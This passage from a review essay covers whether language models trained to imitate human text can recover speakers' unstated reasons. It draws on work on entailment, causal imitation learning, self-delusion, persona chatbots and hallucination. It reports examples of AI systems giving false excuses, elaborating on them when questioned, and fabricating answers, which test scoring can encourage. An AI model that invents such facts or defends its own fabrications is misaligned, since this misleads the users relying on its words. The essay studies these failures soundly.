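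The proof is sound, but its standard is extremely strict, because a single error in any of infinitely many contexts counts as failure. If *n* has an upper limit, the difficulty nearly disappears, because the learner can keep halving the range and find a secret number up to a million with 20 well-chosen questions. A learner that only reads text cannot choose the questions and may need far more. Merrill and colleagues state that they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold. They did show that unlimited true statements can leave a fact undetermined. A person who learned the languages in the proof from the same statements would fail in the same way. The proof does not show whether the reasons for ordinary remarks resemble the secret number.

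### A ceiling on recovering what a speaker meant

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, derived a limit that researchers can test on real data. They treat each use of language as a combination of the speaker's intended meaning *M*, the context *C*, and the utterance *U*. The context is everything other than the current utterance, including who is speaking, what they can see, and the conversation so far. Cheng and Cotterell assume that the speaker and listener share this context.

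They measure uncertainty as entropy, written *H* and counted in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and *n* equally likely possibilities amount to log₂ *n* bits. *H(M | U)* is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains for someone who has only the words. It splits into two parts:

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first part is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows both the words and the context. Cheng and Cotterell consider it small because people usually understand each other. The second part is the information the context adds for someone who already has the words.

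Suppose a stranger finds a slip of paper that says "Sorry, I have an exam tomorrow." The writer may have meant that they weren't coming to a party, couldn't take a shift at work, couldn't lend out a textbook, wanted the music turned down, or couldn't collect someone from the airport. If these are the only possibilities and are equally likely, the stranger's uncertainty is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Someone who heard the writer being asked about the party has no uncertainty, so the first part of the sum is 0 and the second is 2.32 bits.

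The theorem turns this uncertainty into a ceiling on accuracy. Consider any system that converts the words into an internal representation and guesses the meaning from that. If *p* is the probability that its guess is right and |*M*| is the number of possible meanings, then

$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log_2(|M| - 1)}$$

Here *H₂(p)* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The proof uses a standard result, Fano's inequality. Someone who has seen the guess can find the true meaning in two steps. Learning whether the guess was right takes at most *H₂(p)* bits. If it was wrong, learning which of the other meanings is true takes at most log₂(|*M*| − 1) bits. These two amounts have to cover all the uncertainty the representation leaves. The system computes the representation from the words, so the representation cannot leave less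 uncertainty than the words do.

Because *p* appears on both sides of the inequality, the ceiling is the largest *p* that satisfies it. For the slip of paper, log₂ 4 is 2, and a *p* of 0.2 gives an *H₂* of 0.72. The right-hand side is then 1 − (2.32 − 0.72)/2, which is 0.2, and no higher value of *p* works. So no system can beat 20 percent, the same as guessing blindly among five meanings.

The ceiling isn't always so close to the accuracy a guesser can achieve. If the words leave only two of the five meanings possible, with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, the uncertainty is 0.97 bits. The formula then allows an accuracy of about 84 percent, but the best strategy is to always choose the likelier meaning, which is right 60 percent of the time.

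#### Dropped pronouns and colour names

Cheng and Cotterell first checked the theorem on small artificial languages, in which some symbols had a fixed meaning and the meaning of the others depended on context. Accuracy rose as the symbols carried more information and stayed below the ceiling. They then turned to Mandarin, whose speakers often drop pronouns that the listener can work out. After a shared dinner, someone can ask "have chewing gum?" to mean "do you have chewing gum?"

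Their data were 904,996 short subtitles from Chinese television, each with exactly one pronoun, which the speaker had dropped in 20.3 percent of cases. The task was to choose the right pronoun from 12 options, given only one subtitle. A baseline copied the pronoun if it was there and otherwise guessed "I", the most common one, and was right 85 percent of the time. Six language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, three of them also trained on images, barely improved on that. All stayed below the calculated ceiling, which Cheng and Cotterell give as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another.

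The baseline's 85 percent comes mostly from copying. It corresponds to recovering about a quarter of the dropped pronouns, so the models did poorly on the cases that needed inference. Cheng and Cotterell appear to have calculated the ceiling as if the utterance consisted only of the pronoun or its absence, which makes 13 possible forms. That ceiling doesn't strictly limit the models, because they read the whole subtitle, and a verb such as "apologise" may make "I" more likely. The test also didn't measure how well Mandarin speakers do with a single subtitle and no picture, which would have shown how much of the difficulty lies in the material.

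The second test used a game in which two people see the same three patches of colour. One describes a target patch, for example as "darkish red", and the other clicks on it. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. They asked the models to locate the target in the space of all colours from the description alone, and counted an answer as correct if it came within a set distance. For the distance they highlight, the ceiling was 0.70 and every model scored below it. The models had a harder task than the players, who only had to choose among three patches. If the other two patches are green, "darkish red" identifies the target without specifying its exact shade.

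For colours, which shade into one another, Cheng and Cotterell needed a second theorem, and its proof has a gap. They divide the colour space into regions and apply the first theorem to guessing which region the target is in. The proof assumes that any guess close enough to count as correct also falls in the right region, but near a border it may not. If the target is equally likely to be either of two shades just across a border from each other, a guess halfway between them is close enough to both to count as correct, even though nobody can tell which region is right. The figure of 0.70 is therefore an estimate of how much the descriptions leave open, not a strict limit.

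#### What the ceiling does not cover

The first theorem is correct, but it applies to a single utterance without the conversation before it. Cheng and Cotterell say that they do not analyse exchanges of several turns. A transcript usually does contain the earlier turns, and in the party exchange A's question removes all of the stranger's 2.32 bits. The context can be split into the part that the transcript records, *C*₁, and the part that it does not, *C*₂:

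$$I(M; C \mid U) = I(M; C_1 \mid U) + I(M; C_2 \mid U, C_1)$$

Only the last term measures what a reader of the whole transcript misses. The two experiments do not estimate it, because the models saw only one subtitle or description at a time. The term must often be above zero, because people point at things, pause and rely on what they said last week. Its typical size for ordinary conversation is unknown.

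Cheng and Cotterell also set a limit on how well a system can recover what someone meant on one occasion, not on how much it can learn about language and the world in general. The stranger with the slip of paper may know everything about exams and still be right only 20 percent of the time. A system at that limit could have learned all the general background that text contains. So the theorem supports Li's fifth step for particular circumstances, where that step was already plausible, and does not apply to common sense.

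The same inequality applies to the reason for an utterance as well as to its intended meaning, because the mathematics does not depend on what *M* stands for. But we can no longer assume that listeners face little uncertainty. A knows that B is not coming, but may be quite unsure whether the exam is the real reason. The first term of the original sum can therefore be large for reasons, and that uncertainty limits the human listener as much as the machine.

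### Why prediction rewards guesses about the writer

Bender and Koller called it hopeless to reconstruct intents from linguistic forms alone. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that predicting text rewards a system for reconstructing them. A writer's beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate something, and that intention leads to the words. A language model is given only the words, but the writer's beliefs, desires and intention also shape the words that come next, so a system that infers them will predict better. For example, predicting what follows "the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" depends on what else a person with this odd belief is likely to think, even though the belief is false and rare in the training text.

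Andreas demonstrates the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia built from two sets of statements, red and blue. A third of the authors believe only the red statements, a third believe only the blue ones, and a third believe all of them, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes, without the author's name or type. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small neural network to predict them.

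The incentive to account for authorship is easy to calculate if the two sets are equally large and do not overlap. Suppose the first five statements are all red. A red author always writes red statements, while an author who believes everything has a (½)⁵, or 1 in 32, chance of writing five in a row. The chance that the author believes everything is then 1 in 33, and the chance that the next statement is blue is half that, about 1.5 percent. A system that ignored authorship would give blue a 50 percent chance and have a much higher loss.

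The network did learn to tell the authors apart. Andreas could identify an author's type from the network's internal state after the fifth item with 98 percent accuracy. Under the same assumptions, this is about as good as possible, because in about 2 percent of all articles an author who believes everything happens to start with five statements of one colour, and no reader could then know the author's type. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for red authors, 89 percent of the articles it wrote were purely red, so the network also used this information to choose its words. Andreas reports a similar finding from real text. In a model that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, one internal unit tracked whether the reviewer's opinion was positive or negative, although the model had never seen the star ratings.

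The encyclopedia is a very favourable case. It has only three types of author, each recurring thousands of times, and five statements are usually enough to identify the type. Andreas says real text is harder, partly because a person's beliefs and goals are far too many to fit into a short passage, and partly because systems that have to discover hidden causes by themselves often settle on the wrong ones. A few documents with notes on what their authors believed and wanted might help a good deal. Even with the encyclopedia, the network learned only what each type of author believes, not why, because nothing in the articles depended on the reasons.

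### Reading logic off the order of sentences

Andreas relies on examples, but *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that one kind of unstated information, whether one sentence entails another, can be recovered from text. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", though hardly anyone would say both, one after the other. The paper shows that such habits affect the probabilities of sentence pairs.

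In their simplest case, speakers pick at random from the sentences they believe. Suppose half of them have one cat, half have two, and each believes ten sentences. "I have two cats" is true only for the second half, so the probability that someone says it twice in a row is ½ × 1/10 × 1/10, or 0.005. The probability of "I have two cats" followed by "I have a cat" is also 0.005, because everyone who believes the first believes the second. But the probability of "I have a cat" twice in a row is 0.01, while the probability of "I have a cat" followed by "I have two cats" is only 0.005. In this case, the first sentence entails the second exactly when a speaker is as likely to follow it with the second as to repeat it, so someone who knew the probabilities but no English could work out which sentence entails which.

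Real people do not choose true sentences at random. The main result therefore assumes speakers who follow a version of Grice's principles, preferring sentences that tell the listener something new and do not cost much effort. For them, a sentence *x* entails a sentence *y* exactly when

$$\frac{p(x\,y)}{p(x\,\text{end})} = \frac{p(y\,y)}{p(y\,\text{end})}$$

where "end" means that the speaker stops there. In words, adding *y* after *x* is as pointless as saying *y* twice.

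An ideal model of such speakers would contain this information, but collecting it by counting would take a lot of text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that four-word sentences would require a sample of about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and ten-word sentences about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. A learner therefore has to generalise to sentences it has not seen. The three researchers doubted that the language models of the time did this well enough, partly because the test depends on how likely someone is to repeat a sentence word for word, and training gives a model little reason to estimate that accurately.

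Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The scores separated entailed from non-entailed sentences well above chance across several standard datasets, and models that predicted text better generally did better at this too. But the models mostly gave entailed sentences a higher probability as continuations, whereas the theory predicts a lower one. The original version of the test worked better only in some special cases, such as sentences that differ in "and" or "or".

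The reason seems to be that writers restate things, for example to explain them. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other text for sentences that the previous five sentences already entailed. The share ranged from 0.24 percent in Wikipedia to 1.88 percent in a collection of news stories. They estimate that speakers who avoided all redundancy would produce at most about one such sentence in 22,000. People leave a great deal unsaid, but they also say more than listeners strictly need, and a learner can use this redundancy.

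The reversed result supports the general idea better than the particular theory. Sentence order carries information about entailment, and models trained on prediction learn some of it. However, the probabilities alone don't show how to interpret that information, and finding out which way the signal ran required examples that people had already labelled.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also prove a more general result, which does not require speakers to follow Grice. An ideal model's probabilities determine any relation of meaning, provided that whenever two accounts of the meanings differ, some text is more probable under one than under the other. The researchers do not say how to find that text or how long the calculation would take, but their condition is also a useful test for reasons. The fact that exams need preparation passes easily, because if they didn't, people would write different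 things about revision, cancelled plans and sleepless nights. The fact that people sometimes use exams as excuses also passes easily, since they confess it to friends and complain about it in novels.

Whether B's dislike of the host can be worked out from the words depends on whether it affects what B writes. If B grumbles about the host in other messages, a system that reads them has some evidence, as a friend would. If B never tells anyone and would have written the same words without the dislike, any text is equally probable under either reason, and even someone who read everything B ever wrote would have to guess.

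## What goes wrong when a model copies a speaker whose reasons it does not share?

A reader who can't tell why B refused an invitation can leave the question open, but a system that receives one has to reply. Suppose a set of transcripts contains 100 invitations. Seventy people accept, and the other 30 truthfully say they have an exam the next day. The system with the lowest possible loss accepts 70% of the time and otherwise replies, "Sorry, I have an exam tomorrow." It has copied the people perfectly, but a chatbot has no exams, so its excuse is false every time.

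The errors look different if the system answers on behalf of real people, for example as an assistant that handles someone's messages without seeing their calendar. If its users resemble the people in the transcripts, 30 in 100 of them have an exam. The assistant also gives the excuse 30 times in 100, but it can't tell which users have an exam. On average it gives the excuse for 9 users who have one and 21 who don't, and it accepts for the other 21 who have one. It therefore gets 42 replies in 100 wrong, while an assistant that always accepted would get only 30 wrong, although it would predict the transcripts much worse.

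Both failures occur because the system lacks the one fact that made the sentence true when a person said it, not because it lacks general background knowledge. It may have learned that exams need preparation and keep people at home. That knowledge even makes the false excuse more convincing, because the system can go on to name a subject and complain about the reading list.

### Misread causes and missing causes

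Much of the theory of this problem comes from driving and robotics, where researchers call the recorded person the expert. Copying an expert can fail even when the learner sees everything the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two neural networks learn to drive from recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both networks have a low loss on the recordings. But the first learns to brake only when the light is on, which is useless on the road because the light comes on only after the car starts braking. The second has no light to rely on, so it learns to brake for pedestrians.

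De Haan and colleagues cite driving experiments in the video game GTA V as evidence that this happens in practice. A network that also received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than a network without it. But when the networks had to drive, the one with the recent path covered little more than half the distance of the other and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, though these counts varied widely. The paper's remedy is to train a network that can rely on any subset of its inputs. Because the recordings alone cannot show which subset works, the network must then either drive or have an expert consulted about situations where different subsets lead to different actions.

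The pedestrian appeared in both networks' input, so the first network failed by relying on the wrong sign. In the invitation example, the transcript contains no right sign to rely on. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) analyses failures of this kind. In its highway example, a learner uses drone footage to copy how a driver accelerates. The footage shows the positions and speeds of the cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also watches.

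In a simplified version, every quantity is either 0 or 1. The right action depends on the traffic and the tail light together, and knowing the traffic alone doesn't help predict it. The driver always acts correctly and scores 1. In any given traffic, the recordings show each action half the time, so a perfect copy acts at random and scores 0.5 on average. The learner could not score higher by using the footage in any other way.

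Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for a given diagram of what influences what, copying is certain to match the expert's results only if the learner sees enough to account for everything that influences both the expert's action and its result. A hidden cause that affects only the action does no harm. For example, whether someone begins a reply with "hi" or "hey" may depend on a mood that no transcript records, but the mood doesn't make either greeting wrong, so a system can safely copy how often people use each. B's exam, however, affects both what B says and whether it is true, so copying fails unless the system receives the calendar as well as the message.

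This condition is strict because it has to hold for every set of probabilities that fits the diagram. Zhang and colleagues show that the actual numbers in the data sometimes make imitation possible even when the diagram alone doesn't guarantee it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) later extends the analysis to several actions in a row. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) allows for influences that the expert doesn't see either. For example, B might refuse partly because B is tired without noticing it, so B's own explanation would also be incomplete.

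### When a system treats its own words as evidence

The false excuse causes further trouble if the friend asks, "Which subject?" The system produced the excuse at random, but it now continues as if the excuse were true. Everyone in the transcripts who mentioned an exam really did have an exam, so the system predicts what such a person would say and replies "Chemistry".

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this a self-delusion and explains it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. When it has to choose, the model picks a box at random, which gives it a one-half chance of finding the prize, but it predicts a prize with certainty because the opened box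 always contained one in the recordings.

The same calculation applies to the assistant that answers messages for its users. Write *E* for "this user has an exam" and *s* for the sentence about the exam. If a person wrote the sentence, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(E \mid s) = \frac{1 \times 0.3}{1 \times 0.3 + 0 \times 0.7} = 1$$

because everyone with an exam mentions it and nobody else does. But if the assistant produced the sentence at random, it carries no information about the user's calendar, and the probability should stay where it was:

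$$P(E \mid \text{do}(s)) = P(E) = 0.3$$

The notation do(*s*) means that something other than the usual cause brought the sentence about. A system trained only to predict transcripts learns the first formula, and it goes on applying it after the words have become its own. (For a chatbot speaking about itself, the right probability is 0 before and after.)

Ortega and colleagues conclude that a system can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves, and that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions". Their argument is very close to Li's, but it comes from the mathematics of cause and effect and does not depend on what people leave unsaid. Copying does less damage when the user's own words reveal most of the hidden facts, because the two formulas then give nearly the same answer. They differ most when the user's words are ambiguous or uninformative.

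A longer conversation should help, since the friend's replies carry information too. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) identify three conditions for this: the hidden fact must stay the same throughout, the learner must receive some evidence about it, and early mistakes must be possible to correct. Under these conditions, a learner trained on the consequences of its own actions can eventually do as well on average as the expert, while one trained only on recordings may never do so.

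Swamy and colleagues compare two learners in a game where one of five levers is correct and each pull brings a noisy signal of right or wrong. The expert knows the correct lever, but the learners do not. One learner treats its own past pulls as if the expert had made them, and the other discounts them. In some versions of the game, the first learner was still repeating its initial, random choice after 2,000 rounds, which the researchers call latching. It was right in only one game in five, despite constant signals that it was wrong. Small changes in how noisy the signals were, or in how often the expert slipped, could turn this learner's success into failure. The second learner matched the expert in every version where the signals carried any information.

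They found a similar pattern in simulated running tasks with a hidden target speed. Seeing the last five steps as well as the current one made a pure imitator perform sharply worse, but it caused no sharp decline in a learner that received an expert's corrections on its own attempts.

In the invitation example, the friend might write, "I thought your exams finished last week." The assistant should treat this as evidence and give no weight to its own earlier excuse. An imitator learns the opposite from transcripts, because the person who mentioned an exam in them knew more about it than the friend did. Such people correct the friend, and the imitator will do the same.

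Ortega and colleagues propose to correct the delusion by letting the system act and then asking an expert what they would have done at that point. They did not know how to do this from recordings alone. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) suggests that a model can learn the grammar of a language or the rules of a game from recordings, which takes most of the data, and then lose the delusion with only a little further training on the right behaviour. If so, a base model's self-delusion is a poor guide to how a system behaves after post-training.

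### Many lives in one chatbot

A chatbot trained on social media copies many thousands of speakers, so its answers about itself can contradict one another. In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) trained a sequence-to-sequence model on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation and asked it about itself. Its answers placed its home in Los Angeles, then Madrid, then England, and had it born in Canada and raised in Texas. The model's output gave its age as 16 when the question was how old it was and 18 when the question was its age, and listed both psychology and English literature as subjects it had studied.

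Li and colleagues explain that such models tend to choose the likeliest reply, which amounts to a consensus of everyone in the data. In the invitation example, the chatbot would therefore accept every time and never mention an exam. Choosing the likeliest reply hides the problem wherever one answer has a clear majority. Where people's answers vary, as they do for home towns, a slight change of wording can make a different answer the likeliest.

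To fix this, they told the model who was speaking. They gave each of 74,003 Twitter users an embedding, a list of numbers that the model received at every word of a reply and adjusted during training. No one labelled the users' ages or countries. Users who wrote similar replies ended up with similar numbers, so the model could guess that a British-sounding user lived in the UK even if nobody had asked that user where they lived.

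The embeddings helped somewhat. Perplexity fell from 47.2 to 42.2. The BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with the person's actual reply, rose from 0.92 to 1.12 percent, and from 1.41 to 1.66 percent with a method that discourages dull replies. Human judges compared the new model with the old on pairs of questions such as "What country do you live in?" and "What city do you live in?" Excluding ties, they found the new model more consistent in 56.7 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. One simulated user still gave its age as 18 and then 16, and said it studied business and then psychology.

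Even a perfectly consistent version would have named the same home town every time without coming from there, because the embedding makes the model imitate one Twitter user instead of a crowd. The embedding also can't supply facts that change from day to day. An embedding for a student might raise the probability of the exam excuse from 30 to 60 percent in June, but it wouldn't show whether that student has an exam tomorrow.

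### Lines that a machine could not truthfully say

In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) examined how much of the available conversation raises this problem. They took about 100 two-turn dialogues from each of nine sources that developers use to train or test chatbots. They showed these to paid raters in the United States and attributed the second line to a machine called R, described to some raters as a futuristic humanoid robot and to others as a chatbot from 2027. The raters judged on a five-point scale whether R could truthfully say the line, and whether they would be comfortable if it did. After removing careless raters, the researchers had scores from 286 people for 880 dialogues.

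| Source of the line | Share rated impossible for a machine |
|---|---|
| MultiWOZ: bookings and similar tasks | almost none |
| Persuasion for Good: appeals to donate to charity | about 10% |
| Empathetic Dialogues: replies by a sympathetic listener | about 10% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia: chat based on an article | about 14% |
| Reddit | about 20% |
| Multi-Session Chat: strangers getting to know each other | about 30% |
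| Blender: replies by a chatbot trained on such data | about a third |
| PersonaChat: one-sentence self-descriptions | about half |

The order fits the condition Zhang and colleagues derived. A booking clerk's replies depend mostly on the customer's request and a database of restaurants, and a machine can have both. Replies in small talk depend on the speaker's family, body and past, which a machine doesn't have. Blender's high score suggests that its training did nothing to remove such replies.

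These ratings are opinions, and rather unstable ones. Each question had only about four raters, who saw each line outside its conversation. Gros, Li and Yu also found that 80 of the 215 explanations they examined for low or middling scores were unclear. But the differences between sources are too large to be just this noise. Whether the machine was a humanoid or a chatbot mattered little. Leaving out the booking dialogues, the average score for possibility was 3.62 for the humanoid and 3.48 for the chatbot.

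Telling a model that it is a machine may reduce the problem, but it did not solve it in a 2022 study. Gros and colleagues introduced GPT-3 as an AI assistant and gave it 40 opening lines that had tended to draw unsuitable replies. Raters judged about 17 percent of its answers impossible for a machine, with a margin of error from 8 to 25 percent. They found no difference between models with about one billion and 175 billion parameters, which suggests that increasing size alone was not enough to fix the problem. The figures are a poor guide to today's assistants, which developers train much more heavily to describe themselves as AI.

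### Movements without their purpose

The same fault can appear in a machine's actions. In *Don't Copy the Teacher*, Min, Zhu and colleagues (2022) studied TEACh, a collection of recordings in which one person directs another through household tasks in a simulated home, such as making coffee in a clean mug. The person doing the work often took actions the task didn't need. In about a quarter of the recordings, they put an object down and immediately picked it up again, or the reverse. They may have been exploring, bored or confused, but the recordings don't show which.

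A network trained to copy these recordings step by step put down and picked up the same object in 47 percent of tasks in unfamiliar rooms, considerably more often than the people it copied. It tended to repeat a pointless action ten times or more. This resembles latching, though Min and colleagues did not test whether latching was the cause. A person who turns round to look for a mug stops after seeing it. The network apparently learned to turn without learning to search, so seeing the mug would not prompt it to stop.

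Two systems with separate parts for language and planning made such pointless movements less often, one in about 3 percent of tasks and the other in none. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation, because these systems differed from the imitating network in design as well as training, and a planner with fixed rules for carrying out its plan has less opportunity to make pointless movements. All of the systems also completed few tasks. Given the full dialogue and an unfamiliar room, the imitating network completed 0.5 percent of tasks, and the system that made no pointless movements completed 2.9 percent.

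### Copying answers from people who know more

A speaker's knowledge is also a hidden state, and it matters a good deal in supervised fine-tuning on answers people wrote. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in an April 2023 talk that such training can teach a model to make things up. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported his example. If a model learned in earlier training that *Star Wars* is science fiction, a training example that asks for the film's genre teaches it to give answers it has learned. If it never learned the title of the spin-off about Han Solo, a training example with the correct answer, *Solo*, teaches it to produce a title even when it hasn't learned one.

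Suppose people write 100 correct answers and the model already has the information for 70 of them. The other 30 resemble the 30 excuses about exams. In both cases the person had a basis for the words, either a memory or an exam, and the model learns to produce the words without it. The writers can't easily avoid this because they don't know what information the model has. They can also make the opposite mistake by writing "I don't know" when the model does have the answer, which teaches it to hold back.

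In an essay on Schulman's argument, Goldberg (2023) points out that the problem also affects developers who train a small model on a larger model's answers. The larger model has probably learned more facts, so the small one learns to answer just as confidently while knowing less. It may also learn to decline questions that it could have answered. Goldberg says that this argument "provably holds", but it is not quite a proof, because the model might memorise the 30 answers and behave no differently on other questions. Experiments are needed to find out whether it instead learns a general habit of guessing.

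Gekhman and colleagues ran the experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They tested which facts a language model already knew, then fine-tuned it on sets of questions with different shares of unfamiliar answers. The model learned the unfamiliar answers much more slowly than the familiar ones. Its errors on other questions, including ones it had the knowledge to answer, rose roughly in line with the number of unfamiliar answers it learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm. The result supports Schulman's prediction, but the damage also depends on how long developers keep training on such examples.

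Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that base models fabricate answers even before fine-tuning, and that wholly true training text wouldn't prevent this. Their main example is birthdays. A person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so a model can't work it out from a pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a base model to get at least a fifth of the birthdays wrong. People also seldom write that they don't know a stranger's birthday, so the model has many dates to copy and few admissions of ignorance.

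Kalai and colleagues give a separate reason why the errors survive post-training, one that has little to do with imitation. Most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. Goldberg had suggested rewarding correct answers highly, giving a fairly low score for abstaining and punishing errors severely. With 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for an error, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75 percent. Applying such a rule requires someone to score the model's own answers, which copying does not involve.

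You can't infer one person's birthday or exam date from another's, so reading about more people gives a model general background but doesn't help it work out either date. Schulman also proposed letting models look up and cite sources, which supplies the particular fact when a question requires it, as access to the calendar would for the assistant.

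## Do models trained on human text grasp what speakers leave unsaid?

An assistant can learn from a calendar that B has an exam, but not that mentioning the exam is a way of turning down a party. People rarely explain this, because everyone knows it. If Li's fifth step held for such general background, a model trained only to reproduce text should fail tests that require this background. Most conversational models from 2015 to 2021 failed them. Base models released since late 2024 do much better, though still not as well as people.

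### Replies that suit any question

Vinyals and Le published a helpdesk exchange in which a user complains that the browser keeps crashing. The model asks for the operating system, and the user says Linux. Soon afterwards the model asks whether this is a Windows machine, remarks that the machine has Linux, and then asks whether it is Windows XP or Windows 7. It gives commands that work on Linux only after the user repeats "Linux". The model had presumably learned that technicians often ask which operating system a user has, but not that they ask in order to find out.

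The film-subtitle model could use what a user had just told it. Given "my name is david. what is my name?", it answered David, and it did the same with John. It did worse when a user pressed it for a definition of morality. Its replies included "you're not a cop" and "i'm not ashamed of being a philosopher!", and when the user said they enjoyed the discussion, it answered that it was not in the mood for a philosophical debate. Each reply would fit a scene in some film. Vinyals and Le blamed the training objective and the lack of any mechanism in the model to ensure consistency or general world knowledge.

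More often, such models gave dull replies. Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a model on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines and listed its most probable replies. "I don't know" ranked first for "What are you doing?", "What is your name?" and "How old are you?" As a reply to that last question, it scored −0.79, while "Twenty-five" scored −1.64 (the maximum is 0).

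This happens because specific answers vary more than vague ones. Suppose 4 percent of the recorded replies to "How old are you?" are "I don't know", and the rest vary so much that none exceeds 1 percent. "I don't know" is then the most probable reply, although 96 percent of people said something else. The phrase also fits almost any question, and 0.45 percent of all the subtitle sentences contained it.

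Li and colleagues' remedy was to subtract points from replies that are probable whatever the other person said. With *x* for the message and *y* for the reply, they chose the reply with the highest value of

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(y)$$

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 0.04 after the question about age and 0.01 after messages in general, while "Twenty-five" has 0.01 and 0.00001. With λ at 0.5, the comparison is between 0.04/√0.01, which is 0.4, and 0.01/√0.00001, which is about 3.2, so "Twenty-five" wins. A second version adds a model that works backwards from the reply to the message. It is easy to guess the question from "Twenty-five" and nearly impossible from "I don't know".

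On Twitter conversations, the second version raised the number of different word pairs from 10.7 to 27 per hundred words produced, and the BLEU score from 4.31 to 5.22. Li and colleagues did this without retraining the original model. They changed only how they chose among its candidate replies, which already included the more specific ones lower down the list. A dull reply is therefore poor evidence that the model had learned nothing about a question from imitation. But when the model was asked its age, the candidates also included "Five" and "Eight", and no method of choosing among them could determine which was right.

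### Scrambled conversations and scrambled reasons

Researchers can test whether a model uses the earlier lines of a conversation by damaging those lines and checking whether its predictions get worse. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) did this in ten ways on four collections of dialogue in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* They tested a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and recurrent networks, which process one word at a time. Some of the recurrent networks had attention, a mechanism for drawing on particular earlier words. The table gives the models' perplexity on everyday conversations and how much it rose when the history was damaged.

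| Model | Intact history | Words shuffled within lines | Order of lines shuffled | Last line removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 32.9 | +3.4 | +3.4 | +5.1 |
| Recurrent with attention | 29.7 | +2.8 | +2.5 | +4.8 |
| Transformer | 28.7 | +0.2 | +0.8 | +2.4 |

The transformer predicted the replies best, and nonsensical input affected it least. On a second collection, in which strangers chat in assigned roles, shuffling every word raised its perplexity only from 40.78 to 40.79. It seems to have treated each line as a bag of words. A model can therefore achieve a low loss without using most of what gives a sentence its meaning.

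One example shows a limit of the test. A customer tells a shop assistant that they want to buy a silk coat, the assistant points out some handmade ones, and a recurrent model generates the customer's reply, "How much is it?" The model gave the same reply after the researchers shuffled the words of each line. A person who saw "silk", "coat", "buy" and "handmade" in any order might well make the same guess. Much everyday talk is predictable from its topic alone, so training put little pressure on these models to learn more. The models were also tiny, and the everyday collection had only about 13,000 conversations.

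*Probing Commonsense Explanation in Dialogue Response Generation* (Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2021) came closer to Li's subject by testing whether models could tell a good reason for a reply from a bad one. In its main example, a speaker is delighted that someone has found a buyer for the house, and glad to have hired an estate agent. A valid explanation is "I found a buyer for the house causes I am so happy." The researchers used a language model to generate 6,000 such explanations for 1,200 dialogues, and kept the 1,560 that all three annotators judged relevant, plausible and more than a repetition of an earlier line.

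The researchers then made an invalid version of each explanation by swapping cause and effect, negating it, or substituting one that the annotators had rejected. One test measured whether the model gave the reply a higher probability after the valid explanation than after the invalid one. The other continued the conversation with "why" and measured which explanation the model gave a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 percent. Five models that the researchers had not trained further scored between 46 and 64 percent on the first test and between 39 and 60 percent on the second. People scored 90 to 100 percent on a sample.

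When Zhou and colleagues garbled the English of the explanations instead of the logic, some models picked the valid explanation up to 97 percent of the time on the second test. The models had learned to recognize grammatical English but not which reasons support which replies. Even after extra training on half of the explanations, one model reached only about 60 percent when the logic was garbled. One could object that nobody says "I found a buyer for the house causes I am so happy", and that the swapped version has exactly the same words. Still, of all the evidence from this period, this result fits Li's fifth step best.

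### Yes, no and the party on Friday

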